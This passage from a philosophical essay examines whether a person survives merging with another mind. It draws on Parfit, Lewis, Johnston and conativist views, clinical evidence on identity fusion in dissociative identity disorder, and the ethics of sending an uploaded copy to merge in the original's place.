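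Parfit thinks there is no such further fact, but Johnston now thinks there is. In his view, a person continues only if the same individual "embodied will" continues, meaning a conscious subject that values things and can act on those values. If he is right, Albob could remember and love everything Albert did and still not be Albert.

### Thresholds and degrees

If Parfit is right that survival is a matter of how much carries over, there could still be a threshold. Half is a natural place to put it, because people have survived with half their brains destroyed. A person would then survive in any later mind that contains at least half of their psychological structure, meaning their memories, traits, intentions and the links between them. Without a threshold, survival would be partial, and a mind that keeps 70% of a person would give them 70% of what they wanted from survival.

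Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* argues against any sharp threshold with an imagined series of operations. Scientists have recorded the state of every cell in the actress Greta Garbo's brain and body at the age of thirty. In one operation they replace a few of Parfit's cells with cells like hers, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. In other operations they replace more, and in the last they replace them all, so that the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo and certainly not Parfit. If there is always a definite answer to whether he survives, then somewhere in the series a few cells determine whether he lives or dies. No experiment could reveal where, because what the patient believes on waking proves nothing. Parfit finds this incredible. People could agree to draw the line where 50% of the original cells remain, but he thinks it would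 be irrational to welcome 51% as life and dread 49% as death when they had chosen the line themselves.

A threshold rule is also incomplete because cases of brain damage show how much a person can lose, but not how much of someone else a person can absorb. In a merger, retention (the proportion of Albert's structure that the merged mind keeps) is separate from share (the proportion of the merged mind that came from Albert).

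Suppose ten minds of equal size merge and each keeps 90% of its structure. If each mind counts as one unit, the merged mind contains 10 × 0.9 = 9 units, of which 0.9 came from Albert. His retention is 90%, but his share is 0.9/9, or 10%. The two measures come apart in other cases as well (all the numbers are invented):

| Case | Retention | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal minds merge, each keeping 90% | 90% | 10% |
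| Two equal minds merge, each keeping 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A child of eight grows up | 30% | 5% |
| A brain injury destroys most of a mind and adds nothing | 20% | 100% |

All ten minds survive the large merger if survival requires at least 50% retention, but none does if it requires at least a 50% share. Requiring a share of more than half would prevent two people from both being the merged mind, since two separate shares cannot both exceed 50%, but it would also mean that nobody survives a merger of equals.

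The calculation assumes that the ten minds have nothing in common. Real minds share much, such as a language and knowledge of how doors work. If half of each mind's content were common to all ten and nothing were lost, the merged mind would contain 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 units, and Albert's one unit would match about 18% of it.

Albert should care more about retention than about share. The injured patient in the table has lost most of his memories and abilities, and his share of 100% does not make up for that. Adding things to a mind does not by itself take anything away from it. The child grows into an adult whose mind consists almost entirely of later additions, and nobody thinks that learning and growing up are dangerous because they dilute the child.

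But additions can overrule what is already there. In the merger of ten, Albert's wish to spend his life by the sea might survive intact but always be overruled by nine minds that prefer the mountains. Zohny and Savulescu warn of a similar danger, that one mind might be "locked out" while another controls what the merged pair does and says. A locked-out mind could have 100% retention if retention meant only that its structure still existed somewhere. Retention therefore matters only if it measures which memories Albob can still recall and which of Albert's desires still affect what Albob does. A small share is then a warning, because the smaller Albert's share, the more likely other people's desires are to overrule his.

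Partial survival also affects whether merging is worthwhile. Suppose that Albert is certain to keep 90% of himself and values partial survival in exact proportion to how much of him survives. With the earlier invented values of 30 for the benefit and 1,000 for the loss, merging is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −73, the same as with a 10% chance of ceasing to exist. He would need to keep more than 97% of himself for merging to be worthwhile.

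Hardly anyone treats each lost trait as a fixed fraction of dying, though. People lose more than 3% of their memories, plans and enthusiasms in ten years of ordinary life, and they do not think they have partly died. In his 1976 reply to Lewis, Parfit describes people who care less about their distant future because less of what they are now will last until then, and he thinks this need not be irrational. But they only care somewhat less about old age, which is a much weaker attitude. If Albert accepts the changes that come with moving abroad or having children, he should accept similar losses in a merger, unless he thinks it matters that the changes come from someone else.

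### Fast and gradual mergers

Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of a merger affects whether people survive it. A sudden, radical merger could break psychological connectedness even if continuity remained. They call this a kind of death, in which a new identity replaces the old one. In a gradual merger, connectedness may last, and the people who merge may persist psychologically.

It is unclear why the speed of a merger should matter if the result is the same. Suppose Albert could either become Albob overnight, keeping half of his present structure, or lose 1% of what remains of it each month. After 69 months of gradual change, he would also have about half left (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). Each month he would be 99% like he was the month before, but the direct links between Albert today and the final Albob would be no stronger than after the overnight merger.

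The slow route protects continuity, which Parfit defines as a chain in which every link contains enough direct connections. A 99% link is stronger than a 50% one, so Albert has a reason to go slowly if he cares about an unbroken chain. If he cares mainly about how much of his present self will be there at the end, which Parfit thinks is the more important element in survival, going slowly gains him almost six years but leaves no more of that self at the end. It also lets him stop after a year if he dislikes what he is becoming, provided that he still wants to stop.

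Zohny and Savulescu suggest that people could write advance directives stating when a merger should end, like those patients write in case they later become unable to decide. Albert might ask to be separated if his core values changed. They acknowledge that the merger may also change whether anyone still wants the directive carried out. If merging has ended Albert, doctors who followed the directive might have to end a contented Albob for the sake of someone who no longer exists.

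Merging gradually does not solve the logical problem either. If Albert and Bob each gradually become Albob, the two men still cannot both be identical to the one resulting mind. To say that both persist, Zohny and Savulescu need either Lewis's idea that two people can share stages or Parfit's idea that a person can survive in someone without being identical to that person.

### Whether a person's attitudes decide

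On all these theories, Albert can be wrong about whether he would survive, whatever he feels about it. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, however, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend the view that desires and similar attitudes help to determine which later people are the same person as someone now. Whatever Albert wants, he will have many relations to people in the future, including similarity and causal dependence. But on their version of the view, which of these relations counts as his survival depends on which one his concern for himself follows.

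Braddon-Mitchell and Miller use the example of teletransportation. Martha believes that she would survive it, and Phyllida, who cares about her body, believes that she would not. They agree about how the machine works, that there are no souls, and what the word "survive" means in English, but they still disagree. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to see what fact the two women could still disagree about, and conclude that each may be right about herself. Johnston defended a related view in his 2010 book *Surviving Death*, that people's deepest attitudes towards the future determine which future bodies will be theirs.

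On this view, Albert would survive as Albob if he looked forward to Albob's experiences as his own and worried about Albob's pains as he worries about next week's visit to the dentist. Bob would not survive the same operation if he felt no such concern for any mind that contains somebody else. If Bob felt as Albert does, both would survive. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer to treat being the same person as a relation between stages of a life, not as numerical identity, so this need not make Albert and Bob the same man.

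On this view, the belief that merging is death could make itself true. Someone who holds it may feel no self-interested concern for the merged mind, and without that concern the merged mind is not a continuation of that person. Survival depends on the concern rather than the belief, so a belief that rests on a mistake might not have this effect. If Albert dreads merging only because he thinks his soul would be lost, and then stops believing in souls, his concern may extend to Albob after all. But if he still dreads merging after all his factual errors are corrected, he is right to refuse. His belief that merging is death would then no longer be independent of his wish to preserve his identity, because what he wishes to preserve would help determine whether the belief was true.

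One objection to making survival depend on people's attitudes is that those attitudes usually depend on whether people think they would survive. They fear losing their bodies or memories because they think the loss would kill them. Albert wants to know whether he would survive so that he can decide how to feel about merging, and it does not help him to hear that the answer depends on how he feels. The view also seems to make survival too easy. If a drug could make Albert care about Albob as he cares about himself, a doctor could make a fatal operation safe by giving him a pill beforehand. Defenders can reply that attitudes only select among relations that really exist, so nobody can survive being shot by coming to care about a stranger. But the pill would only change which existing relation Albert cared about, and the view allows that change to determine whether he survives.

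Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also acknowledge a general worry that views like theirs lead to radical pluralism about persons. If what counts as the same person varies with people's concerns, there may be as many kinds of person as there are patterns of concern. A merger would combine these patterns in one mind, and a court deciding whether Albob owed Bob's debts would have to find out how Bob had felt about the future.

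The answer also depends on whose attitudes count. Albert may dread the merger, while Albob may look back on Albert's life with affection and regard it as its own. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller require only that the relation matter to at least one of the two stages, so Albob's attitude might be enough. Johnston objects to letting later attitudes decide, because they would then help determine how many people existed in the past. If he is right, only attitudes towards the future should count, and Albob's affection could not show that Albert was wrong to fear the merger.

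Johnston has since given up the view he set out in his 2010 book. He now rejects every theory on which survival consists only of bodily and psychological connections, because he thinks such theories make ethics unworkable. His main example is the "personite", a stretch of a person's life that thinks and feels much as the whole person does but is not a person. If someone commits a crime at fifty and goes to prison at sixty, punishing the person may also punish a personite that began after the crime and is innocent of it. On Lewis's account, Albob would be much like a personite, a thinking, feeling stretch of two lives that is not itself a person. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to reassure people about merging. It is less clear whether the argument refutes attitude-dependent survival, since Johnston leaves his readers to find the matching problem for his own earlier views.

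If attitudes do matter, Albert has another reason not to rely on what merged minds tell him. A hundred of them might say, truthfully, that the people they came from survived. But people who volunteer to merge probably already extend their concern for themselves to a merged mind, so their survival would not show that Albert, who feels no such concern, would also survive.

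## A clinical comparison: identities that resist integration

The nearest real decision to merging with another person comes up in the treatment of dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. Someone with this diagnosis has two or more distinct identity states that control their behaviour at different times. An identity may have its own name, age and memories, and it usually speaks of itself as "I" and of the others as other people. Some therapists try to join the identities into one, and some identities object. Clinicians write as if each identity had its own wishes. That wording is convenient and is used here, but whether it is literally true is disputed.

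### Integration, fusion and cooperation

Clinicians use "integration" for the whole process of undoing the divisions in a patient's mind, which starts long before any identities join and continues afterwards. Fusion is the moment when two or more identities feel themselves join and lose all sense of being separate. Final fusion is the point when the patient has one unified self instead of several. Parfit also uses the word "fusion" for an imagined case in which two people become one, but the patient has one body throughout.

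The alternative to final fusion is what clinicians call resolution, in which the identities remain distinct but cooperate well enough for the person to live an ordinary life. Final fusion corresponds to full merging, while resolution is closer to Zohny and Savulescu's harmonized pair, who share a good deal but remain separate.

Treatment usually takes years. Therapists first try to make the patient safe and stable, then work on traumatic memories, and then focus on joining the identities. Some therapists mark a fusion with a ritual in which the patient, often under hypnosis, pictures two identities coming together. The ritual is meant to confirm a change that therapy has already produced. If a therapist presses for fusion too early, identities may try to please the therapist by pretending to disappear.

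### Why identities resist

Therapists report that some identities think of fusion as death. Identities also resist for other reasons, for example because they hold memories that the patient cannot yet bear. *Parallel-Distinct Structures of Internal World and External Reality* describes becoming one self as overcoming a fear of loneliness, and says that the identities also strive for unity. In *When Parts Begin to Merge*, a patient describes an ongoing fusion with Maria, a fierce protector the patient had needed as a child, and writes that integration involves both grief and growth.

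Most of these objections would disappear if something other than survival were guaranteed. An identity that fears loneliness needs company, and one that guards a memory needs the patient to be able to cope with it. Only an identity that expects to cease existing has Albert's objection, and there are no good figures on how common that is. *Six-year follow-up of the treatment of patients with dissociative disorders study* (Myrick, Webermann and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to measuring resistance. Therapists rated how much stress came from resistance among the identities and from fear of change, and the average fell from 6.0 out of 10 at six months to 4.1 at six years. But the score combines the two sources of stress, and it comes from 26 patients at six months and 50 at six years.

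Therapists respond by treating every identity as a legitimate part of one person, avoiding favouring any of them, and encouraging them to negotiate. They don't usually try to prove that an identity will survive integration, but they do argue when an identity insists that it has its own body and that suicide would kill only the others. That belief is dangerous as well as false, because an identity that acted on it to outlive the others would die with them.

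In *Psychodynamic Psychotherapy of Multiple Personality Disorder and Allied Forms of Dissociative Disorder* (1995), the psychiatrist Richard Kluft describes how resistance can fade. His patient Christa was at first unaware of her other identities. Kluft used hypnosis to reach them and asked whichever one was in control to report what the others said, as if their words were its own thoughts. The identities gradually became aware of the same daily events and gave one another time for their separate interests. The younger ones felt themselves growing up, and the male ones accepted that they were part of a woman and stopped demanding a separate life. An identity usually merged with Christa without further prompting once it had worked through a traumatic memory and she could remember the memory too.

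These identities seem to have lost their reasons for staying apart, and nobody had to persuade them that they would survive fusion. But Kluft writes that every session implicitly encouraged integration, and patients with this disorder are highly hypnotisable, so his expectations may have shaped what the identities came to want. Not everything joined at once, and months after her last identity had fused, Christa still sensed a closed-off area of strong feeling, which took more therapy to reach.

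### How many patients fuse, and whether it lasts

The share of patients who reach final fusion varies widely between studies. Kluft reports the highest figures. His *The Treatment of Dissociative Disorder Patients* (1993) reviews 123 patients, 20 of whom were still in intensive treatment when the study ended. Of the 103 whose treatment had finished or broken off, 83 (81%) had reached stable integration. About 6% later relapsed into the full disorder, and about a quarter still showed some dissociative habits or traces of separate states.

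A 1986 study by the psychiatrist Philip Coons followed 20 patients for an average of 39 months, and only 25% fused completely and stayed fused. Kluft offers several explanations for the gap between these results and his own. Most of his patients were privately treated and well educated, and experienced therapists saw them about twice a week. Coons's patients attended a state hospital clinic, mostly once a week, and 19 of their 20 therapists were treating their first case.

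Myrick and colleagues surveyed ordinary therapists in several countries whose patients had joined a large study about six years earlier. Only 102 therapists replied, roughly a third of those who had started. Of these, 63 were still treating the same patient. Among the 39 patients who had left, five (12.8%) had finished treatment successfully with full integration and another five without it. Most of the others had moved away, run out of money, fallen ill, or left because they were dissatisfied or not ready to continue. The survey didn't follow up the patients who had left, so it cannot show whether the five who integrated stayed integrated.

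None of these studies had a control group, and they shared no common measure of fusion. The first standardised measure appeared only in 2014, when Barlow and Chu tested a questionnaire on eleven women in *Measuring fragmentation in dissociative identity disorder*. *A review of dissociative disorders treatment studies* (2009) found that patients who integrated had fewer symptoms than those who did not. Fusion may reduce symptoms, or patients who are already recovering may find it easier to fuse.

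The most recent review, *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026), is more sceptical still. It concludes that the diagnosis is poorly validated and that no specific treatment has good evidence behind it. The two randomised trials it describes tested early help with managing emotions, not fusion. It is reasonably clear that some patients fuse and stay fused for years, but nobody knows what proportion would do so under ordinary treatment.

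Patients who do fuse still have to adjust. *The Postunification Treatment of Multiple Personality Disorder* (1988) reviews the therapy records of 91 unified patients and finds recurring difficulties, including bodily and psychological changes, altered relationships, and the need to stop using self-hypnosis to escape distress.

### People who would rather stay multiple

Many patients don't want final fusion. Kluft reports that over 70% of his patients who first chose cooperation later came back to work towards integration. Their old divisions had become disabling again under pressure, or keeping the identities separate had left them open to further abuse. Few patients with stable integration chose to give it up, and only one or two did so because they preferred a divided life. A preference for staying separate therefore seems to change often. But Kluft favoured integration, and patients who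 had settled happily into cooperation had less reason to return to him.

*Functional Multiplicity vs Integration* criticises research of this kind. It was written by the Stronghold System, a group of identities who share one body and who founded an association for people who live as they do. They object that Myrick and colleagues asked only therapists, not patients, and did not report how many patients wanted to fuse. They also argue that a therapy aimed at fusion does not test "functional multiplicity", their term for living well as several. These criticisms are fair, although the Stronghold System have no outcome figures of their own.

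Interview studies show what such a life can be like. *Multiplicity* reports interviews with people who identify as having several selves. Their memories were mostly intact, although not every self shared every memory. One participant, Marigold, could decide which self was in control, while another, Dylan, who had a diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder, sometimes lost time. *Reaching internal consensus* analyses interviews with 15 people who are both transgender and plural (they experience themselves as more than one), and examines how their identities make decisions together. The interviews show that some people want their selves to be neither isolated nor fused. But the participants already described themselves this way, so the interviews cannot show how many patients could live like this, or for how long.

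### Whether fusion wrongs an identity

A therapist who fuses the identities of a patient with dissociative identity disorder may seriously wrong an identity that doesn't want to fuse. The philosopher Tim Bayne examines this possibility in *Moral status and the treatment of dissociative identity disorder* (2002). Many bioethicists believe that certain psychological properties are enough to give a being full moral status, and according to a widely held model of the disorder, individual identities have them. If both claims are true, standard treatment may sometimes eliminate a being with full moral status against its will.

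Bayne thinks this argument should make supporters of the psychological view of moral status hesitate, because most people find it very hard to believe that the treatment is unethical. Someone more confident in the psychological view than in psychiatric practice could instead conclude that the treatment is unethical.

One can also deny that identities have the required properties. Some researchers have argued that identities must be more than metaphors for emotional states, because they differ in physiology and in performance on memory tests. Harald Merckelbach and colleagues reject that inference in *Alters in dissociative identity disorder*. Such differences are weak evidence, since the same person's heart rate and recall can differ between calm and panic. Roepke and colleagues add that although patients report amnesia between identities, most experiments have failed to confirm it. They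 also describe a rival account of the disorder, in which media portrayals and therapists lead suggestible people who already have a mental disorder to attribute their symptoms to different personalities.

*Identity, control and responsibility* (2002) describes the patient as one person with a serious mental disorder whose features delude the patient. If that is right, an identity is mistaken in believing that it is a separate person and that fusion would kill a person. Its fear of fusion can still be real, and a therapist has reason to treat that fear gently, as a doctor would treat a patient's terror of a harmless operation.

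The remaining reply is that fusion does not eliminate anyone. When Christa's identities merged with her, she kept their memories. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, much of what mattered to them continued. It is uncertain how much, because an identity that had lived mainly to protect a frightened child might have little influence on a woman in her forties.

Only this last reply could help with merging two people. Albert and Bob are clearly two persons, each with full moral status, so nobody could justify merging them against their will by calling one of them a metaphor. Albert and Bob would need a reason to think that they, or what they care about, would survive the merger.

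Consent is also more complicated in therapy. Therapists advise against fusing identities before they are ready, which is sensible whether or not identities have moral status. But if every identity had a permanent veto, one of them could keep the patient ill. In studies that Roepke and colleagues cite, 48–78% of patients had harmed themselves and 60–86% had attempted suicide. If Albert vetoes a merger with Bob, both men may miss out on some benefits, but neither is left ill.

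### One brain and one life

A patient who accepts fusion to escape years of distress may still value separate existence highly, just as Albert might risk a merger if he were dying. We therefore can't infer from the patient's decision that a healthy mind would give up its identity as easily.

A patient's identities also share one brain and one history. On the usual trauma-based account, they formed because a child never developed a single sense of self, not because an adult mind broke apart, so fusion completes a development that normally happens in childhood. Albert and Bob each completed that development separately. If survival depends on the brain or body, the patient clearly survives fusion, since the same living brain is there before and after. This doesn't reassure two people whose brains would have to be joined.

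Still, Christa's case suggests that a demand for separate existence can end without anyone challenging the wish to exist. The male identities had believed they were separate males and came to believe they were parts of one woman. This was a change in belief, the second premise of the argument for refusing to merge. Albert could not change his mind in quite the same way, because he and Bob really are two people. He would have to come to believe that he could continue in Albob despite that.

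Gradual sharing might help him to believe this, as it seems to have helped Christa's identities, but it might only wear down his resistance. The clinical evidence cannot show which, because once an identity has fused, nobody can ask it separately whether it got what it wanted. Therapists also cannot copy an identity and let one version fuse while the other stays apart, so the clinical cases do not test whether a mind that refuses to merge would agree if a copy of it could remain separate.

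## Copying a mind first, when the copy also wants to survive

An upload who refuses to merge could send a copy instead. Suppose Albert, an economist, and Bob, a physicist, are uploads who are both unwilling to merge. Each makes a copy of himself, and the copies are to merge while Albert and Bob carry on with their lives. Both could then consult a mind that knows economics and physics without having merged themselves. But Albert's copy, Al, may want to survive as much as Albert does.

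### What the copy inherits

Al has all of Albert's memories and preferences, including the wish "I must continue", but in Al that wish is about Al rather than Albert. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares entirely selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The nationalists would describe their preferences in the same words, yet they could end up on opposite sides of a war. Armstrong thinks each copy would similarly want "everything to me!" and would try to take any gain for herself.

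Al can therefore refuse without having changed his values. He remembers approving the plan, but he expected to be the original when he did. Learning that he is the copy matters to him, just as learning that he was the shopper with the torn sack mattered to Perry. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) makes a similar point about a duplicate called Dup. If Dup does not want to be tortured, his belief about which person he is will motivate him to act.

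Better copying technology would not make a copy more willing to merge. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveys people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, keep expressing that enthusiasm. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of someone who refuses to merge will keep refusing.

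Parfit noticed a closely related problem in a footnote to his 1971 paper. In the case he was discussing, surgeons divide a person's brain between two bodies. Before the operation, this person can form what Parfit calls q-intentions, which are like ordinary intentions except that someone else may carry them out. He might q-intend to continue his career as one of the resulting people and to try something new as the other. To do this, he must be able to tell the two apart in advance, perhaps as the left-hander and the right-hander, and have reason to believe that neither will abandon the intention he inherits.

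A person torn between duty and desire cannot solve his dilemma by q-intending to do his duty as one successor and what he desires as the other, because the successor assigned the duty would face the same dilemma.

Albert wants the benefits of merging but also wants to survive, so he plans to have his copy, Al, merge instead of him. The plan is flawed because Al wants both things too, so each would want the other to be the one who merges. Al is even less likely to cooperate than the successor with the duty, who is at least undecided, because Al inherits Albert's conclusion that the benefits of merging are not worth his own existence.

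### Whether the original should start

Suppose the merged mind's help would be worth 20 to Albert, and merging would cost Al 100, after allowing for anything he might gain from it. Doing nothing counts as zero. (These values are invented, like the earlier ones, but on a different scale.)

If Albert is sure that he will remain the original, he expects to gain 20 and makes the copy. Al then wakes up and refuses to merge, because merging is worth −100 to him and refusing is worth zero. Albert has gained nothing, and a second person now has his memories. If Albert foresees this, he won't make the copy unless he can hold Al to the plan.

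Perhaps he should not be so sure of remaining the original. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers a machine that "faxes" people to Mars and asks, if the original stays alive on Earth, what makes you sure that you would wake up as the copy on Mars. One can equally ask what makes Albert sure that he would not wake up as Al, since both minds will remember falling asleep as Albert. If he thinks he is equally likely to wake up as either, the plan has an expected value of

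½ × 20 + ½ × (−100) = −40,

and he never starts. More generally, if *q* is the probability he gives to waking up as the copy, the expected value is 20 − 120*q*, which is positive only while *q* is below one sixth.

Albert could lower *q* by making more copies. If he made six and only one had to merge, there would be seven minds in all. Assuming each of the six who stayed apart gained 20, the expected value would be (6 × 20 − 100)/7, or about 2.9, and he should start. But the copy who had to merge would still lose 100 and would still refuse.

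The question "Which one will I wake up as?" may have no answer for Albert to be uncertain about. He may already know everything that will happen: one mind will wake up on the old machine and one on the new. Armstrong avoids such probabilities and works out decisions from how much the copies care about one another. If Albert cares equally about both later minds and adds up their outcomes, the plan is worth 20 − 100, or −80. If he averages the outcomes, it is worth −40. If he cares only about the mind on the old machine, it is worth 20.

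Albert could also care unequally about himself and Al. *Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses an agent who cares more about successors with greater mass. Albert might give Al a tenth of his concern and keep the rest for himself, which makes the plan worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. But if Albert favours himself because he is himself, Al inherits that bias and favours himself too. Al keeps nine tenths of his concern for himself, so for him the plan is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100, or −88. A stronger bias of this kind makes Albert more willing to start the plan, but it also makes Al care less about Albert.

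### Whether copying ends the original

Albert might also fear the copying itself. If identity requires psychological continuity that has not branched, then once Al wakes up, neither he nor the mind on the old machine is the person who went to sleep. The copying was meant to preserve Albert's identity, but on this view it would end that identity before any merge.

Parfit thinks it would be a mistake to regard division as death. He says a person might lose his identity by multiplying, but to treat that as dying is "to confuse nought with two". He compares someone who makes this mistake to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference with division is that the extra years run at the same time.

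This is a good answer to someone who is afraid of dying. It is weaker for a mind that wants strict identity and accepts the rule against branching, because such a mind should refuse to be copied at all. It should also fear being copied in secret, though it would notice nothing if that happened. Most people who want to preserve their identity probably don't want something they could lose this way.

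On the closest-continuer theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, the original usually survives copying. A later person is the same as an earlier one if he continues the earlier one more closely than anyone else does. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that persons cannot undergo fission on this theory. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes how it applies to Dave, whose mind someone copies into a computer without harming his brain. BioDave, who has the old brain, is a closer continuer than DigiDave in the computer, so Dave survives as BioDave. If the process had destroyed the brain, Dave would have survived as DigiDave.

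With an upload the result is less clear, because the mind on the old machine and the mind on the new one have the same memories and run the same program. Albert has the advantage only if it matters which machine a mind runs on. According to Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, Nozick lets people decide, within limits, which kinds of continuity count and how much. An upload may well have decided that hardware doesn't matter, since otherwise he might never have agreed to leave his brain. If so, Albert and Al tie, and on Nozick's theory neither is the original. If a technician loaded Albert's file onto two identical new machines and wiped the old one, the two copies would certainly tie.

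Nozick did not think a tie was as bad as death. He suggested that people could look at their branches through "Platonic glasses", seeing them as the nearest thing to their own continued existence that the world allows, and care about each branch as they care about themselves. Parfit replied that this might be useful to believe but is wishful thinking. Cooper defends Nozick by appealing to his later view that a belief's symbolic value can help make it rational. Even if Cooper is right, this way of seeing Al doesn't help Albert's plan, because if Albert cares about Al as he cares about himself, he has a strong reason not to make Al merge.

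Chalmers also mentions the objection that the theory makes survival depend on things outside the person. Suppose Al agrees to merge because Albert is safe on the old machine, but that machine burns out an hour before the merger. Al is now Albert's closest continuer, so by the theory he is Albert, and a merger that would have spared Albert may now end him. A sensible agreement would cancel the merger if the original were lost.

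### Promises made before copying

Before the copying, Albert could promise that whichever of them turns out to be the copy will merge. Parfit allows for "q-promises", which one person makes and a successor keeps, and Al would remember making this one. Armstrong assumes that people can generally commit their future selves, for example by making a public pledge or by leaving money with someone who releases it only if they comply. But he makes an exception for future selves who have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences, and he says this includes selfish copies. Al remembers the promise, but his preferences differ from the ones Albert had when he made it, since Albert wanted Albert to survive and Al wants Al to survive.

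A promise may still influence Al if he dislikes breaking his word. Suppose he would lose 100 by merging and 40 by refusing, with 10 of the 40 from guilt and 30 from forfeited money. He would refuse unless the loss from refusing exceeded 100. For someone who fears merging as death, the penalty would have to be worse than death, such as a credible threat of prolonged suffering, and consent given under such a threat is worthless.

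Rewards have a different problem. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to split off short-lived copies for menial tasks and to reward them with a long retirement at a slower speed. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review of his book, doubts that uploads would be as rational as he expects, since people often aren't. Al would object more simply that he cannot enjoy a retirement after the merger if the merger ends him. If he retired first, he would face the same choice at the end of his retirement, and he would have more of his own life to lose.

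Armstrong argues that if several agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all bound to cooperate. This is plausible when cooperation benefits them overall. If the merged mind's help were worth 150 to Albert instead of 20, and he gave equal weight to both later minds, the plan would be worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 100, or 25. He would have good reason to start the plan and to want Al bound to cooperate. When the help is worth only 20, he wants Al bound only if he cares much less about Al than about himself, in which case he is using Al.

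A stronger method would be for Albert to change his own motives before the copying. Armstrong suggests agents might do this if they had access to their motives. Albert could replace "I must continue" with a wish that at least one of the two continue, or the technicians could leave the preference out of Al. Either way, Al would be a copy without Albert's original preference.

### Copies that do not know which they are

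Al refuses because he knows he is the copy. Suppose Albert and Al wake up in identical virtual rooms, and each has to say whether the copy should merge before anyone tells him which one he is. As long as their minds and surroundings are identical, they will give the same answer, so neither can choose merging for the other while sparing himself. If each gives equal weight to being Albert and being Al, both will say no when the help is worth 20 and yes when it is worth 150.

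This has one clear advantage over a promise, because Al himself consents after he has come into existence. But his consent depends on not knowing who he is, the fact that matters most to him, so the merger has to happen before he finds out. Once he knows, his expected value falls from 25 to −100, and he will want to withdraw.

People do accept risks in this way. If ten soldiers draw straws for a dangerous mission, the one who draws the short straw can't complain that he didn't know beforehand who would get it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because any of the soldiers could have drawn the short straw, while Al was the copy from the start.

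The method is also fragile, because a noise in one of the rooms could make the two minds different. Armstrong warns that cooperation between agents who are not identical can turn into a negotiation over who gets what.

### Merging a copy that has never run

Albert could also keep Al as a file without running it. A computer would combine that file with Bob's, and the first new mind to wake up would be the merged one. Al's file would contain the information that makes Albert want to continue, but no second mind would yet have that wish, just as storing a description of fear on a disk does not make anyone afraid.

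This remedy also addresses Albert's worry about waking up as the copy. If merging ends people, he cannot wake up as the merged mind, and no unmerged copy exists for him to wake up as. If he can wake up as the merged mind, merging is not the end he feared. The merged mind may well inherit "I must continue", but that "I" is the merged mind, which nobody is asking to stop existing. This remedy is better than the others because it does not require a mind to act against its wish to survive.

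But it may not be technically possible. Sotala and Valpola expect that a brain and an exocortex would take at least days, and more likely months or years, to become one mind, because each would have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant. If two uploads also had to learn to work together, Al would need to be awake while he merged, and he could object halfway through. Software might calculate the finished connections instead, but if it did so by simulating months of learning in enough detail, that might amount to running Al anyway.

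Someone would still need to consent to making the copy. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about making conscious digital copies of people, points out that a mind cannot consent to its own creation. It suggests that a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, could consent on the new mind's behalf and set conditions. The people whose stored data is used to create the mind could instead consent to that use once they know the risks.

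Albert and Bob can permit the use of their files, but the merged mind has interests of its own, since it might wake up confused or in pain. A guardian could insist that the operators suspend it at the first sign of serious trouble, as the essay recommends for digital copies.

### Whether anyone may force the copy

If Al is running and refuses the merger, Albert's earlier consent does not bind him, even though Al seems to remember giving it. If Al is a new person, he only q-remembers Albert's consent, and Albert cannot consent to the end of somebody else's life. If Al is in some sense the person who consented, he can change his mind, as a kidney donor can on the way to the operating theatre. It might be fair for Al to inherit some of Albert's debts, but not an obligation to stop existing.

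Chalmers finds it natural to think that DigiDave has some rights, but not BioDave's rights to Dave's possessions and friends. He adds that if Dave survives equally as both, whether they have the same rights becomes an uncomfortable question. Al's right to refuse a merger doesn't depend on the answer, because he has that right as a conscious person who can say no and doesn't need to inherit it from Albert.

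If merging ends a person, forcing Al to merge is killing him. Some people would think this less serious than an ordinary killing because Albert is still alive. Choi's *Uploading the Mind* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg on "partial deaths", in which an emulation dies and someone restores it from a backup, so it loses only its memories since the backup. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, Cerullo asks whether uploads might keep our definition of death, and Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who takes a drug at a party and will not remember the evening. That person expects to carry on the next day with a gap in their memory, not to die when the party ends.

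By this measure, Al would lose very little if he were forced to merge a minute after the copying, especially since the merged mind might remember that minute. He would lose much more after ten years of separate life. But unlike the person at the party, who expects to wake up the next morning, Al does not expect to wake up as Albert. Chalmers says that if he were killed, the survival of a perfect twin might be some consolation to him, but that from a self-interested point of view this would still seem much worse than surviving himself. A backup would console Al's friends more than it would console Al. Even if merging is not death, ending his separate life after he had refused would be a serious wrong.

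An operator might try to avoid using force by deleting Al whenever he refused, reloading him from the file and trying a new argument. If each fresh copy had a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreement in 60 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. An agreement obtained this way would reflect the operator's persistence rather than what Al wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. Such a ban would rule out this method if it also covered copies that had objected to merging.

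### What advance directives can settle

Albert might sign an advance directive before the copying, instructing others to merge Al even if Al objects. But such directives are meant for people who can no longer decide, and Al can decide for himself.

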